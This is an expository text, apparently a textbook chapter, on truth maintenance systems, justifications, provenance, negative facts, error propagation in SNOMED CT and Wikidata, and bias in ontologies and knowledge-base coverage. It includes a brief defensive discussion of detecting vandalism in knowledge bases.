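Reiter pointed out that a program with defaults must remember where it used them. If his travel system plans a trip from Palo Alto and then learns that the customer starts from Los Angeles, it should redo the first leg, and possibly the last, but keep the rest. To do this, it must record with each conclusion the defaults that conclusion depends on. Programs that keep such records became known as truth maintenance systems. Despite the name, they keep a program's beliefs consistent with one another but cannot check whether those beliefs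 are true.

Early truth maintenance systems (TMSs) held one consistent set of beliefs at a time, which made it hard to compare alternatives. *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) describes a design that holds many sets at once. De Kleer had worked on programs that find faults in electronic circuits. These programs assume that every component works, predict the readings, and use any contradiction to narrow down which components might be broken.

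His design has two parts. A problem solver draws the inferences and reports each one to the truth maintenance system, which treats statements as indivisible symbols and only records what depends on what. It uses four notions:

- An assumption is a decision to take something for granted.
- An environment is a set of assumptions.
- The label of a statement lists the smallest consistent environments from which the statement follows, given the inferences reported so far.
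- A contradictory set, which de Kleer calls a "nogood", is an environment from which a contradiction follows.

For Ana, let *Complete* be the assumption that the office's property records are complete, *Income* that her recorded income is correct, and *Residence* that her recorded residence is current. The problem solver reports four inferences:

```
Residence                           ->  Ana is resident
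Income                              ->  Ana's income is 900
Complete                            ->  Ana owns no property
resident, income 900, no property   ->  Ana is eligible
```

To find the label of the last conclusion, "Ana is eligible", the system joins one environment from the label of each of the conclusion's three conditions. It does this for every possible combination, then discards any result that contains a contradictory set or a smaller environment already on the list. Here only one combination exists, so the label is {Complete, Income, Residence}.

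Now suppose a clerk discovers that nobody has updated the property register since spring, and the office withdraws *Complete*. This leaves the environment {Income, Residence}. A statement still holds if at least one environment in its label is a subset of this one. "Ana is resident" and "Ana's income is 900" still hold, but "Ana is eligible" does not. The problem solver does not need to repeat any reasoning. The office no longer has grounds for calling Ana eligible, but it has not shown that she is ineligible.

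A statement can also have more than one environment in its label. If Ana signs a declaration that she owns nothing, the office can name a further assumption, *Declaration*, that what she signed is true. The problem solver reports that "Ana owns no property" also follows from this, and the labels become:

```
Ana owns no property:  {Complete}
                       {Declaration}
Ana is eligible:       {Complete, Income, Residence}
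                       {Declaration, Income, Residence}
```

The office can now withdraw *Complete* without making Ana ineligible. An inspector can see that *Income* and *Residence* appear in both environments, so these deserve the most careful check.

A contradictory set arises if, for example, a tax office file puts Ana's income at 1,200. Call the assumption that this file is correct *Tax*. Her income cannot be both 900 and 1,200, so {Income, Tax} is contradictory, and the system removes from every label any environment that contains both assumptions. Conclusions that depend on only one of the two remain available. The system does not determine which file is wrong, so somebody has to find out.

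With n assumptions there are 2ⁿ possible environments. De Kleer still considered the design practical with as many as 1,000 assumptions, because labels contain only the smallest environments and the system never builds most of the others. On complex problems, however, labels can grow too large to be useful.

### Justifications and how a program finds them

De Kleer called each reported inference a justification. Researchers who work on ontologies use the word for something larger, a set of stored statements that is just enough to produce a conclusion. Peñaloza (2020), in *Axiom Pinpointing*, gives the definition in a general form. Let O be an ontology that entails a conclusion c. A subset M of O is a justification for c if

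1. M entails c, and
2. no proper subset of M entails c.

The second condition means that every statement in M is necessary to it. Another justification for the same conclusion may still have fewer statements.

Suppose that the benefits office works under an open world and stores these six statements:

```
1  Ana is resident.
2  Ana's income is 900.
3  A resident with an income under 1,000 and no property is eligible.
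4  Ana owns no property.
5  Ana lives in the Mill Street hostel.
6  Nobody who lives in the Mill Street hostel owns property.
```

A simple algorithm finds one justification for "Ana is eligible". It starts with the whole list and tests each statement once, deleting it if the conclusion still follows from the remaining statements and keeping it otherwise. Going from 1 to 6, it keeps 1, 2 and 3. It deletes 4, because 5 and 6 also establish that Ana owns nothing, and then keeps 5 and 6, which are now both needed. The result is {1, 2, 3, 5, 6}. Going from 6 to 1, it deletes 6 and 5 and keeps the rest, leaving {1, 2, 3, 4}.

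Both results are correct, but seeing only one could mislead an inspector. Statement 6 is a sweeping claim that somebody could well disprove. If that happened, an official who had seen only the justification containing it might think Ana's case had failed, although statement 4 would still support it. Removing a conclusion requires removing at least one statement from each of its justifications.

A conclusion may have a very large number of justifications. Peñaloza illustrates this with ontologies whose statements are one-way links between points, where a justification for "one can get from v to w" is a path from v to w. If getting from v to w takes n stages, and each stage offers two routes through different midpoints, there are 2ⁿ paths. With 20 stages there are only 80 links, but 1,048,576 justifications. No algorithm can list them all without taking exponential time, because the list is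 that long. One common method reduces the wasted effort by finding a justification, deleting one of its statements, searching again, and repeating this for each statement in turn.

Algorithms of this kind treat the reasoner as a black box, calling it repeatedly without changing it. The explanation service in Protégé, a widely used ontology editor, works this way. The alternative is to modify the reasoner so that it records which statements it uses. To find every justification, it must then continue after the first proof, which means switching off some of the shortcuts that make reasoners fast. The statements in a black-box justification are enough to derive the conclusion, but the reasoner may have used different ones when it first reached that conclusion. This matters to someone trying to work out what happened in a particular run, but not to someone who only wants to know whether the conclusion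 follows.

Justifications are closely related to de Kleer's labels, which would contain the same sets of statements if every stored statement counted as an assumption. *Semiring Provenance for Lightweight Description Logics* (2023) shows how a system can tag each statement with a symbol and carry the symbols through its inferences. For Ana, the resulting formula would be "(1 and 2 and 3 and 4) or (1 and 2 and 3 and 5 and 6)". Each alternative in the formula is one of her two justifications.

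Peñaloza's definition requires a monotonic logic, so it does not apply directly under a closed-world assumption. If the knowledge base contains only statements 1, 2 and 3, they are enough to make Ana eligible under that assumption, and a program could display them as the full explanation. But the conclusion also depends on the absence of a property record, and no subset of the stored statements can include that absence.

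Explanations that trace a particular run have a similar gap. *Knowledge-Level Explanation*, from the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, describes a facility much like MYCIN's WHY and HOW that shows only the facts and rules people gave the system, so that users don't need to know anything about the proof procedure. This works for positive rules like those in the textbook's examples, but when a rule contains "not", users need to know what the procedure does when a proof fails. The textbook also describes a "whynot" question, which asks why the system failed to prove something. An official who asked it about Ana's property could discover that the office has no record either way, but would have to think of asking.

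### Where a statement came from

A justification traces a conclusion back to stored statements, and provenance records show where those statements came from. PROV, a family of standards from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), describes provenance in terms of entities, activities and agents. In Ana's case, the recorded income of 900 is an entity derived from another entity, her payslip. The activity that produced it was data entry on a certain date, and the agent was the clerk.

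Wikidata, a public knowledge base that volunteers and automated programs edit, uses part of this vocabulary. *SQuIREL* (2026), which proposes a measure of how richly Wikidata describes a thing, explains that Wikidata can hold a fact in two forms. The first is a bare subject-relation-object statement. The second passes through an extra node, to which editors can attach references to sources and qualifiers such as the dates between which the fact was true. PROV's "was derived from" relation connects that node to each reference. A program that reads only the bare statements misses the dates and sources.

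Editors can also rank a Wikidata statement as preferred, normal or deprecated. They deprecate discredited claims instead of deleting them so that the claims stay visible. Razniewski and colleagues counted about 20,400 deprecated statements, which were usually outdated or known to be false.

These records help an inspector decide whom to ask and which entries to distrust. They do not establish that a source is right, that the clerk copied the figure correctly, or that the payslip shows income in the regulation's sense. A rank is only an editor's judgement. More importantly for Ana, provenance can be recorded only for statements that exist. If her file has no property entry, it has nowhere to record whether anyone searched the land registry.

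### Writing down completeness and negative facts

Much recent work on open knowledge bases tries to fill that gap by recording absences as explicit statements. Razniewski and colleagues regard both the open-world and closed-world assumptions as too extreme, because an open world with only positive statements can never give the answer "no" and a closed world gives it far too often. They survey compromises that treat some parts of the knowledge base as closed and others as open.

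One compromise is a general rule called the partial completeness assumption. If the knowledge base lists at least one value for a person and a relation, the program assumes that the list is complete. If it lists none, the program assumes nothing. Under this rule, the program concludes that Ben, who has one flat on record, owns no other property, while Ana's case remains undetermined.

A completeness assertion is more specific. It states that the knowledge base has every true statement of a certain form, such as all the students Marie Curie advised. If the office asserted that it has all of Ana's property records, a program that found none could derive that she owns no property. The assertion could appear in the explanation, where an official could dispute it. A cardinality assertion gives the number of true statements of a certain form. If Curie received 37 awards and the knowledge base lists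 2, it has about 5% of them.

People rarely write such assertions, so researchers have tried to predict completeness from indirect signs, such as whether a list has stopped growing or whether the person is famous. In tests on Wikidata and another large knowledge base, YAGO, a combination of signs scored 90% or more for nine of ten relations on a measure that penalises both false alarms and misses. The exception was marriage, where it was still hard to predict whether somebody had more spouses than the knowledge base listed.

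The other approach is to store negative facts directly. Wikidata lets an editor state that a relation has no value for some subject, for example that Angela Merkel has no children. Razniewski and colleagues counted about 20,600 of these statements in a knowledge base of over 100 million items, or roughly one per 5,000. Such a statement can have a reference like any other. If "Ana owns: no value" cited a dated land registry search, an inspector could see that someone had checked the registry and when, which the empty file does not show.

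The number of negative facts is practically endless, so some methods generate only the interesting ones. Peer-based inference compares a person with similar people. Stephen Hawking's peers include many winners of the Nobel Prize in Physics, and his entry lists other awards but not that one, so the method generates the statement that he did not win it. Crowd workers judged 81% of a sample of such statements correct and 44% worth noting. For a later version, which compares people within ordered groups such as successive prizewinners, the figures were 91% and 54%.

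That still leaves roughly one false statement in eleven, and each would look as definite as a fact an editor had checked. The later version attaches an explanation to each proposal, for instance that the previous three winners of a prize all studied at a university this person did not attend. The explanation shows why the fact is interesting, but whether it is true still depends on the partial completeness assumption. *Improving Knowledge Graph Embeddings through Contrastive Learning with Negative Statements* (2025) has already used 453,325 statements produced this way to train a program that predicts missing links.

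Negative statements also need to be readable. *Rethinking OWL Expressivity* (2024) notes that OWL can already state that a relation does not hold between two individuals, such as that a certain fruit is not part of a certain orange plant. According to *From Metadata to Meaning* (2026), people find negations and exact numbers in OWL hard to follow, partly because they run through unnamed intermediate nodes. Both papers favour packaging each statement as a unit with a plain sentence attached, so that a user sees "this fruit is not part of this plant". Researchers have not settled on one form, and *Three Types of Negation of Triple and its Elements and an Extension* (2026) proposes another.

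### Assumptions that nobody declared

De Kleer's method could withdraw *Complete* because someone had named that assumption. Suppose instead that the problem solver uses negation as failure and reports "Ana owns no property" as a fact. The label of that statement is then the empty environment, meaning that it depends on no assumptions, and the label of "Ana is eligible" becomes {Income, Residence}. These labels are correct and complete relative to the inferences the truth maintenance system receives, but an inspector who relies on them will check Ana's income and residence and not the property records.

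De Kleer recognised that deciding which assumptions to create can be difficult, and left that decision to the problem solver or its designer. He recommended attaching an extra assumption to an inference to make it easy to withdraw later, but this requires somebody to suspect in advance that the inference might fail. The benefits office might do this for its property register, but it is much less likely to name the assumption that Ana's income and the limit of 1,000 are in the same currency, at least until someone with a foreign employer applies. Completeness assertions and provenance records have the same weakness, because they exist only where someone thought to write them.

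Inspectors can find some undeclared assumptions by experiment. If they run the same knowledge base under a closed world and then under an open one, every answer that changes from "yes" to "unknown" depended on something missing from the knowledge base. Ana's answer would be among them. This works because the inspectors already know that the convention exists and can change it. The test would not help them find the assumption about currency, because that assumption is the same in both runs.

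## How false statements enter a knowledge base, spread and are found

A statement can be in plain view in a knowledge base and still be false, and inference procedures do not check for this. Even a sound procedure, one that derives only what the stored statements entail, passes a false statement on to its conclusions. In this small ontology, line 2 is false:

```
1  Every whale is a mammal.
2  Every whale is a fish.
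3  Every fish has gills.
4  Moby is a whale.
```

A sound reasoner derives that Moby is a fish and that Moby has gills. It does the same for every other whale on record, so one false line adds 1,000 false conclusions to a knowledge base with 500 whales. Each conclusion follows from what the knowledge base contains, so someone who checks only the reasoning will find nothing wrong.

Suppose somebody adds a fifth line, "No mammal is a fish". This is a disjointness axiom, a statement that two classes share no members. Reiter's theorem prover lacked such an axiom in the case of Fido the dog. The reasoner can now derive both that Moby is a fish and that Moby is not, so it reports a contradiction.

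The reasoner cannot identify which line is false. Lines 1, 2, 4 and 5 together produce the contradiction, and removing any one of them ends it. An editor who deletes line 1 gets a consistent ontology in which whales are fish. A consistency check can find a false statement only if that statement conflicts with something else in the knowledge base. If line 1 had not recorded that whales are mammals, line 2 would have conflicted with nothing, even with line 5 present.

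### How the foot came under the pelvis

SNOMED CT is a clinical terminology, an ontology of the diseases, procedures, body parts and other things that clinicians record. *A harmonized SNOMED Clinical Terms components quality assurance framework* (Lee, Minshall and Lau, 2026) reports that its December 2025 edition has more than 378,000 concepts and that over 80 countries use SNOMED CT. Each concept has "is-a" links to broader ones, so a hospital can search for heart disease and find patients with any type of it. The terminology's authors write some of these links. A program called a classifier derives others from the concepts' definitions, for example by placing an injury under the region of the body it affects.

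Rector, Brandt and Schneider (2011), in *Getting the foot out of the pelvis*, examined this hierarchy because they needed it for two practical projects. They checked a subset of the concepts for common diagnoses and found serious errors in some of the most familiar. Myocardial infarction, or heart attack, was not classified under ischaemic heart disease. Diabetes was classified under diseases of the abdomen, probably because the pancreas is there. An injury to the artery on top of the foot was classified as an injury to the abdomen and to the pelvis.

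The error about the foot has its origin in the way SNOMED CT describes anatomy. An injury to a finger is an injury to a hand, although a finger is not a kind of hand. To get such conclusions from is-a links alone, the authors use three concepts for each body part, a scheme set out in SNOMED International's *Anatomical Concept Model*. "Entire heart" covers whole hearts, "heart part" covers anything that is a proper part of a heart, and "heart structure" covers both. For the finger, the links are:

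```
entire finger      is-a  finger structure
finger part        is-a  finger structure
finger structure   is-a  hand part
hand part          is-a  hand structure
```

From these the classifier can derive that an injury to a finger structure is an injury to a hand structure. The scheme is easy to misuse, however. The definition of a finger amputation must refer to the entire finger, because losing a finger is not losing an arm. If the definition uses the "structure" concept instead, the classifier will place amputation of a finger under amputation of the upper limb.

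The arteries of the foot probably reached the pelvis through a related mistake. Rector and colleagues named the treatment of branches in anatomy as something to reformulate systematically instead of patching. Blood gets to the foot through a series of arteries that runs from the abdomen through the pelvis and down the leg, each a branch or continuation of the one before. If authors treat a branch as part of the artery it comes from, the ontology will contain links like these, in simplified form:

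```
foot artery structure     is-a  leg artery structure
leg artery structure      is-a  pelvic artery structure
pelvic artery structure   is-a  pelvis structure
```

The classifier then correctly derives that the foot artery is a pelvis structure and that an injury to it is an injury to the pelvis. An author working on one artery at a time could easily find each link reasonable, but the links rest on a false general claim, that whatever branches off an artery is located where that artery is. Héja, Surján and Varga (2008), in *Ontological analysis of SNOMED CT*, had already criticised the terminology for this sort of confusion, in which is-a links are mixed with other relations, mostly "part of".

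A clinician who records a foot injury may never see the word "pelvis", because it is several links further up. A search program follows all the links, so a researcher who looks for pelvic injuries will get patients with injured feet.

To find the causes, Rector and colleagues started from diseases that clinicians know well and read upwards through the hierarchy, since a concept has far fewer ancestors than descendants. They traced each anomaly to a suspected cause, changed it, ran the classifier again and checked that the change had only the intended effect. Most of the problems were systematic errors that the classifier had spread, and many of the causes could be identified only with its help. The work took less than three person-months. They called it an "experiment of opportunity" and did not claim to have found every problem or that experts would agree on every point.

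### Why the classifier missed what reviewers found

Nothing in SNOMED CT contradicted the claim that the foot's arteries were in the pelvis. A statement that no foot structure is a pelvis structure would have exposed the error, but the logic SNOMED CT used, a dialect called EL, could not express disjointness, as *Using the Abstraction Network in Complement to Description Logics for Quality Assurance* (Wei and Bodenreider, 2010) explains. The classifier could not even flag a concept that was both a procedure and a body structure. *Why Do It the Hard Way?* (Rector and Brandt, 2008) had argued for a more expressive logic, on the grounds that better tools and faster computers had removed many of the original reasons for the restriction.

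The two errors that Wei and Bodenreider studied in detail were omissions, which contradict nothing, so a more expressive logic would not have exposed them. In the first, SNOMED CT listed "specimen obtained by amputation" and "surgical excision sample" side by side, but a medical reviewer pointed out that an amputation is a kind of excision, so the first should come under the second. The classifier would have derived this link if "amputation" had been placed under "excision", but those were also listed side by side, so the specimen and procedure hierarchies were consistent with each other.

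The other error was a duplicate. "Leukocyte specimen" was classified under "white blood cell sample", although leukocytes are white blood cells. A classifier treats two concepts as equivalent if their full definitions are logically the same. An author had marked "leukocyte specimen" as primitive, meaning that its definition gives conditions that every such specimen meets but not enough to identify one, so the classifier could not recognise that the two concepts were the same.

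The reviewers found these errors with a method that sorts concepts into small groups by the kinds of relation they have. An expert who sees a short list of supposed siblings can notice that one is the parent of another. Experts have the opposite weakness to classifiers, because they tend to concentrate on a small part of the terminology and may not foresee what a change will do elsewhere. Experts and classifiers therefore work well together. When Wei and Bodenreider placed amputation under excision in their own copy and ran the classifier, it moved the specimens to the right place without further editing.

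Later auditing programs have used the names of concepts, which have no logical meaning for the classifier. For example, "phlebitis of the anterior tibial vein" contains every word of "phlebitis of tibial vein", which suggests that the first concept should be classified under the second. One such program proposed 3,228 missing links. A physician checked a random sample of 100 and confirmed 89. The names that McDermott distrusted are evidence here of what the authors meant, but somebody with medical knowledge still has to judge each proposal.

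### What faulty links do to a search for patients

Hao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitatively assessing the impact of the quality of SNOMED CT subtype hierarchy*, measured how errors in the hierarchy affect searches of patient records. They collected 407 missing and 48 wrong is-a links that experts had confirmed as errors and that were still uncorrected in the September 2023 US edition. They then searched the diagnosis records of about 7 million patients from American hospitals and clinics, each time looking for patients with a given concept or any concept below it in the hierarchy.

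A missing link lowers recall, the share of the relevant patients that a search finds. Let N(c) be the set of patients with concept c or any concept below it. If the link from c₁ to c₂ is missing, then for a search on c₂ or on any concept p above it,

recall = |N(p)| / |N(c₁) ∪ N(p)|

A wrong link lowers precision, the share of the patients found who belong in the result. The effects varied enormously, as these examples show:

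| Faulty link | Fault | Patients found by a search on the broader concept | Patients it should have found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osteoarthritis of knee is-a arthritis of knee | Missing | 47,552 | 660,907 |
| Lesion of joint is-a finding of lesion | Missing | 2,165 | 1,605,587 |
| Cerebellar ataxic gait is-a cerebellar gait | Missing | 33,246 | 33,249 |
| Finding of thought content is-a disturbance in content of thought | Wrong | 212,681 | 8 |
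| Closed injury of head is-a closed wound of head | Wrong | 201,061 | 193,926 |

A search for arthritis of the knee would have found 7% of the patients. Searches on the broader concepts above it would have missed a much smaller share, presumably because many of the same patients were linked to those concepts by other routes. Average recall across all these searches, including the one for arthritis of the knee, was 87%. Of the 48 wrong links, 16 had no measurable effect because the data contained no patients with the concepts involved.

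Hao and colleagues also report that the losses of recall and precision were statistically significant, with p-values below 0.001. This is weak evidence about how much the errors matter, and the individual figures are more informative. A missing link can only lower recall or leave it unchanged, so a test of whether typical recall is below 100% will come out positive even if nearly all the losses are tiny.

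These figures assume that the rest of the hierarchy was correct, but sometimes it was not. Experts found that SNOMED CT classed toxic encephalopathy, a brain disorder caused by poisons, as a kind of toxic metabolic encephalopathy, when the link should have gone the other way. According to the study, a search for toxic encephalopathy found 67,908 of 192,904 patients, a recall of 35%. But about 125,000 of the 192,904 were included because of another wrong link, from metabolic encephalopathy, which the study also lists. The true recall was therefore probably higher.

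### Types of fault

Researchers have used many different terms for such faults. Lee and colleagues extracted 251 usable terms from 70 studies and sorted them under eight quality factors. They also distinguish errors of commission, where something is present that should not be, from errors of omission, where something is missing. The table gives an example for each factor.

| Quality factor | Example of a fault | Type of error |
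|---|---|---|
| Clarity | A name with two possible meanings | Either |
| Conciseness | Two concepts for white blood cell specimens | Commission |
| Consistency | Similar scans with differently built definitions | Either |
| Correctness | Diabetes under diseases of the abdomen | Commission |
| Comprehensive domain coverage | No link from osteoarthritis of the knee to arthritis of the knee | Omission |
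| Completeness | A scan with contrast dye placed under a parent that does not mention the dye, although one that does exists | Omission |
| Currency | A term that medicine no longer uses | Commission |
| Conformance | A concept that breaks the editorial rules | Commission |

Plain falsehood is only one of the eight categories. In a trial of the framework, one of its developers audited 58 Canadian concepts for computed tomography scans and found potential issues in 38. All involved omissions, inconsistency or rule-breaking rather than plain falsehood. The most common problem with the concepts themselves, in 28 cases, was their status as primitive or fully defined, the same setting that had hidden the duplicate leukocyte specimen. Assigning issues to the categories is still partly a matter of judgement. When all three developers independently classified ten of the issues, they agreed on six.

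SNOMED CT's records show a similar pattern. When its editors retire a concept, they usually give a reason. By December 2025 they had retired 38,888 concepts as duplicates and 32,800 as ambiguous, but only 2,545 as erroneous, which in these records means a technical error. They do not record reasons for retiring links, so the records do not show how many is-a links they removed for being false.

### Wikidata's class hierarchy

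Wikidata's editors work with much less supervision, and Wikidata does not compute the consequences of its statements. False statements spread when people's queries follow the links between items. The two most important links are "instance of", which connects Douglas Adams to the class of humans, and "subclass of", which connects humans to persons. Editors often confuse them.

Patel-Schneider and Doğan (2024), in *Class Order Disorder in Wikidata and First Fixes*, looked for this confusion with a test that needs no subject knowledge. A first-order class, such as "ship", has only individual things as instances. A second-order class, such as "watercraft type", has only first-order classes as instances, and so on upwards. No class with instances can have two orders. But in June 2024, Wikidata's links made 3,238 classes third-order and made 3,159 of those second-order as well.

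Several people were instances of themselves, which was enough to prevent "human" from being a first-order class. Patel-Schneider and Doğan also found 591 items that were instances of an individual human. For example, "Bennifer", the nickname for a celebrity couple, was an instance of Jennifer Lopez. A single wrong statement caused 538 of the 591 by making a class called "Ogham Person Concept" an instance of "human" instead of a subclass.

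Of 120 items that were instances of themselves, directly or through subclass links, they then judged 113 to be wrong and removed one link to break each of those loops. The other seven were very general classes, such as "entity", that are correctly instances of themselves. They also corrected a link high in the chemistry hierarchy that had caused conflicts for over 3,000 classes below it.

The results were mixed. An item's instances can have instances of their own, and the length of this chain sets a minimum for the item's order. The number of classes with an implausibly high minimum order of six fell from 1,413 to 722. But the number of third-order classes that were also second-order rose from 3,159 to 3,446. In biochemistry, for example, "protein family" was still second-order by one route and third-order by another. Other editors were also working between the two counts, so the repairs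 were not the only cause of these changes.

In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Semantic Inconsistencies in Wikidata's Classification Hierarchy*, Zhao and Takeda (2025) sampled five rounds of 100 items from each of six subject areas. Their rules flagged at least 40% of the items in most areas, and between 80% and nearly 100% in areas such as genetics and geography. The rules were deliberately strict and counted surplus links as errors even if they were true, so these percentages are not rates of false statements.

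Zhao and Takeda recognised this and proposed measuring risk instead of error. One of their measures uses a language model to compare an item's description with those of its parent classes, then increases the score for items with many parents. Nishi-Wakamatsu Station in Japan scored 1.48, far above the threshold of 0.60. Its ten parent classes include both "railway station" and "human settlement", which are quite different things. But "mining of metal ores" also exceeded the threshold, at 0.68, although its parents, "mining", "extractive industry" and "industry", are all correct. The measure can direct editors to untidy entries, but editors must still decide whether anything in them is false. Zhao and Takeda built a web tool that shows editors these risks.

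### Checking data against constraints

Instead of waiting for a contradiction, a knowledge base's maintainers can state what its data must look like. SHACL, the Shapes Constraint Language, is a W3C standard for doing so. Its constraints are grouped into "shapes", and a program called a validator reports every item that does not fit its shape. Researchers have expressed Wikidata's own constraints in SHACL, as Zhao and Takeda mention. In plain English, a shape for the benefits office might be:

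```
Every applicant must have
   exactly one monthly income, which is a number of at least 0
   exactly one property entry: a holding, or a dated search that found none
```

SHACL is better than an OWL reasoner for finding gaps in records. Ana's file has no property entry, so the SHACL validator would report it. If an OWL reasoner were given the similar statement that every applicant has a property entry, it would report nothing, because under the open-world assumption it would infer that Ana has an entry nobody has recorded.

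The validator misses several kinds of error. If Ana really earns 1,200 a month and a clerk has entered 900, the entry passes because it is a single number above zero. The validator also applies a shape only to the items it is meant for, so a wrong class can hide another error. If a clerk has filed Ana under "enquirer" instead of "applicant", the validator will not report her missing property entry. Somebody also has to think of each constraint beforehand. A rule that nothing may be an instance of itself would have caught the humans in Wikidata who were recorded as instances of themselves, but it would also have flagged "entity", where the link is correct.

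Checks on published ontologies have similar limits. SNOMED International runs over 200 automated database query scripts on each release of SNOMED CT. Lee and colleagues note that these mainly test whether the files conform to the rules, and much less whether the content is right. A statement that wrongly places a foot artery in the pelvis can therefore pass these checks.

### Deliberate false entries

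Some people enter false statements on purpose. Checks on the form of an entry can catch crude vandalism, such as an insult in place of a date of birth, but not a plausible wrong date. Someone who wants to poison a knowledge base, so that programs relying on it reach a particular wrong conclusion, has a strong reason to choose entries that pass these checks. A false subclass link would be especially harmful because everything below it inherits the error.

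Logical checks cannot distinguish a lie from an honest mistake, so defenders consider who made an edit as well as its content. Using the record of who made each change, they can review and reverse all edits from a suspect account. Detection programs score new edits on signs such as the account's age, the wording and whether the edit deletes a reference.

Even an accurate detector produces many false alarms if vandalism is rare. Suppose 200 of 100,000 edits are vandalism, and a detector catches 95% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the honest edits. It will flag 190 cases of vandalism and 998 honest edits, so about five out of six alarms will be false. Detectors also commonly learn from edits that other editors have already reversed. Their measured accuracy therefore mostly reflects how well they find the kinds of vandalism that people notice, which may not include careful poisoning.

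### Correcting errors one at a time

Despite these problems, people can identify, count and correct individual errors in explicit statements. Hao and colleagues found that, of 812 missing links confirmed by six earlier studies of SNOMED CT, 368 were in place by September 2023. Of 67 links in the March 2022 edition that a physician had confirmed were wrong, 19 had been removed. Some of these corrections may have been unrelated to the studies, but anyone can compare the two editions to see whether a particular link has changed.

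The classifier spreads corrections as well as errors, as it did for the amputation specimens. Rector and colleagues wanted SNOMED CT to keep its logic for this reason. They estimated that a small team with good tools could check the common diagnoses thoroughly in under two years.

Errors are harder to correct when nobody is in charge of the whole knowledge base. Of the 6,379 Wikidata classes that could not have a fixed order, 3,037 had just one item causing the problem. Each of these may be easy to fix, but someone has to look at the item and decide which link is wrong, while other editors keep adding new errors. Patel-Schneider and Doğan suggest that the editing software should warn editors who are about to create a loop. They attribute the lack of such warnings partly to hostility towards anything that makes Wikidata harder to edit.

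## Bias in categories, coverage and generalisations

Editors can remove a false link from SNOMED CT or Wikidata once somebody has found it. But a knowledge base can be one-sided even when none of its statements is plainly false, and then there may be no particular statement to correct. Suppose a knowledge base accurately lists 100 physicists, 11 of them women. A program that uses the list to estimate how likely a physicist is to be a woman will get 11%, whatever the true share, because the figure depends on whom the editors chose to add.

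Bias can lie in an ontology's classes and relations, in the choice of people and things to describe, or in general statements about groups.

### Which classes and relations exist

*Bias in ontologies* (Keet, 2021) sorts the possible sources of bias into eight types. Keet uses "bias" broadly, to include engineering choices that may harm nobody.

| Type | Example of a choice | Deliberate? |
|---|---|---|
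| Philosophical | Whether abstract things exist | Yes |
| Purpose | Whether ventilation is a treatment with participants or a yes/no field | Yes |
| Science | Whether a virus is an organism | Yes |
| Granularity | Whether to count former soldiers simply as civilians | Either |
| Linguistic | Whether to have one class for rivers, when French has separate words for those that reach the sea and those that join another river | Either |
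| Socio-cultural | Whether a person can have several spouses | Either |
| Political or religious | Whether to call a group "terrorist" or "aggrieved" | Either |
| Economic | Whether obesity is a disease, which affects who pays for treatment | Yes |

Authors may also make the choice without noticing, and readers often cannot tell whether they did. If an ontology lacks some subclasses, its authors may have thought them unnecessary or may have run out of time, and readers could find out only from a note in the ontology.

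One of Keet's examples is Genet, an ontology that Keet helped to build. It represents several ethical theories, so that a robot could, for instance, follow its owner's moral preferences. Its first version allows four kinds of thing to have moral value. In simplified form:

```
1  Whatever has moral value is a human, a non-human animal,
   part of nature or another sentient being.
```

Suppose a user thinks that robots have moral value too, and adds two lines:

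```
2  Every robot has moral value.
3  No robot is a human, a non-human animal or part of nature.
```

The reasoner derives that every robot is a sentient being, because line 1 allows no other possibility. If the user adds the belief that machines cannot be sentient, the reasoner derives that no robots can exist. To keep all these beliefs, the user has to rewrite line 1, and the result is no longer compatible with Genet. An ontology meant to serve many ethical theories therefore still determines which beings can matter morally.

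In this case, the user can at least trace the unwelcome conclusion to a written line, but a missing class may produce no warning. Kraft and Usbeck's survey of 18 papers on social bias in knowledge graphs, *The Lifecycle of "Facts"* (2022), mentions a medical example in which gaps in the ontology led to under-reporting of race-specific incidents.

A restrictive category can also lead a reasoner to draw false conclusions from true entries. If an OWL ontology allows each person only one spouse, a reasoner may infer that a man's two correctly recorded wives are the same woman, as it did with Mia's two birth mothers.

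Keet also examined three ontologies for COVID-19 data from mid-2020 and found some bias in each. In CODO, the only family member who could be recorded as infected was a spouse, which doesn't suit households with grandparents or live-in domestic workers. COVoc, designed for labelling research papers, had a class for male but none for female, so papers about infection in women were harder to find. These are one researcher's judgements, and Keet calls the assessment preliminary.

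### How Wikidata records sex or gender

The Wikidata property P21, "sex or gender", shows how hard it can be to avoid a contested choice. Wikidata's editors settled on this name as a compromise in January 2014, according to the Moore Library's *Wikidata and Gender* (2017). *Queer Religious Representation on Wikidata* notes that the property's alternative English names include "biological sex", "gender identity" and "gender expression". These can differ for the same person, so a reader of a P21 value may not know which one the editor meant.

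The permitted values raise another problem. *Modelling Gender Diversity* points out that Wikidata records a transgender woman as "transgender female" and any other woman as "female". A search for the value "female" leaves out transgender women. If editors used "female" for both, the search would include them, but historians would lose a way to find transgender people.

Editors have debated since 2013 whether to split P21 into two properties. A split would remove one ambiguity, but many sources do not specify whether they mean sex or gender, so editors would often have to guess. Anyone searching for women would also have to choose between the properties.

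The way P21 was filled made these problems worse. Metilli, Melis and colleagues (2024), in *Do you care about my gender?*, report that the community began with a narrow binary view of gender and wanted to add as much data as possible quickly. Some of the data came from programs that inferred a person's gender from their name. Over ten years, Wikidata acquired gender data for more than nine million people, with significant errors. Notes from a talk, kept on Wikimedia Phabricator, describe a dispute in which editors who cared most about completeness prevailed over those who cared most about correctness.

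### Whom the knowledge base covers

Wikidata's entries on people over-represent men and researchers. According to one count in Kraft and Usbeck's survey, 70% of the people were male and 20% female, and most of the rest had no recorded gender. "Researcher" was the most common occupation, although only about 2% of people in the United States are researchers. DBpedia, a knowledge graph drawn from Wikipedia, mostly covered the Western, industrialised world.

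In *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata*, Kronk (2026) analysed entries for 6.5 million people, using data from August 2026. Women made up 28.7% of those with a recorded sex or gender, and 11.2% of physicists. Citizenship was recorded for 38% of people. Western Europe and North America accounted for about 53% of the citizenship statements but have 14% of the world's population.

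Wikidata entries also vary in detail. *Filling in the Blanks?* (Ripoll, Reeves and colleagues, 2025), a review of 45 papers on gaps in Wikidata, covers one study in which Western artists typically had four times as many statements as non-Western artists. For works of art, the ratio was nine to one.

Some of Kronk's figures are less certain than they appear. Of the 1.84 million birthplaces it could classify, only 2.5% were rural, against 27.4% of the world's population. But it could not classify another 508,000, often because they lacked coordinates. Small villages seem especially likely to lack them, and Kronk suggests adding coordinates to village entries. If all the unclassified birthplaces were rural, the rural share would be almost 24%. The true share is probably in between, so the gap could be much smaller than it seems.

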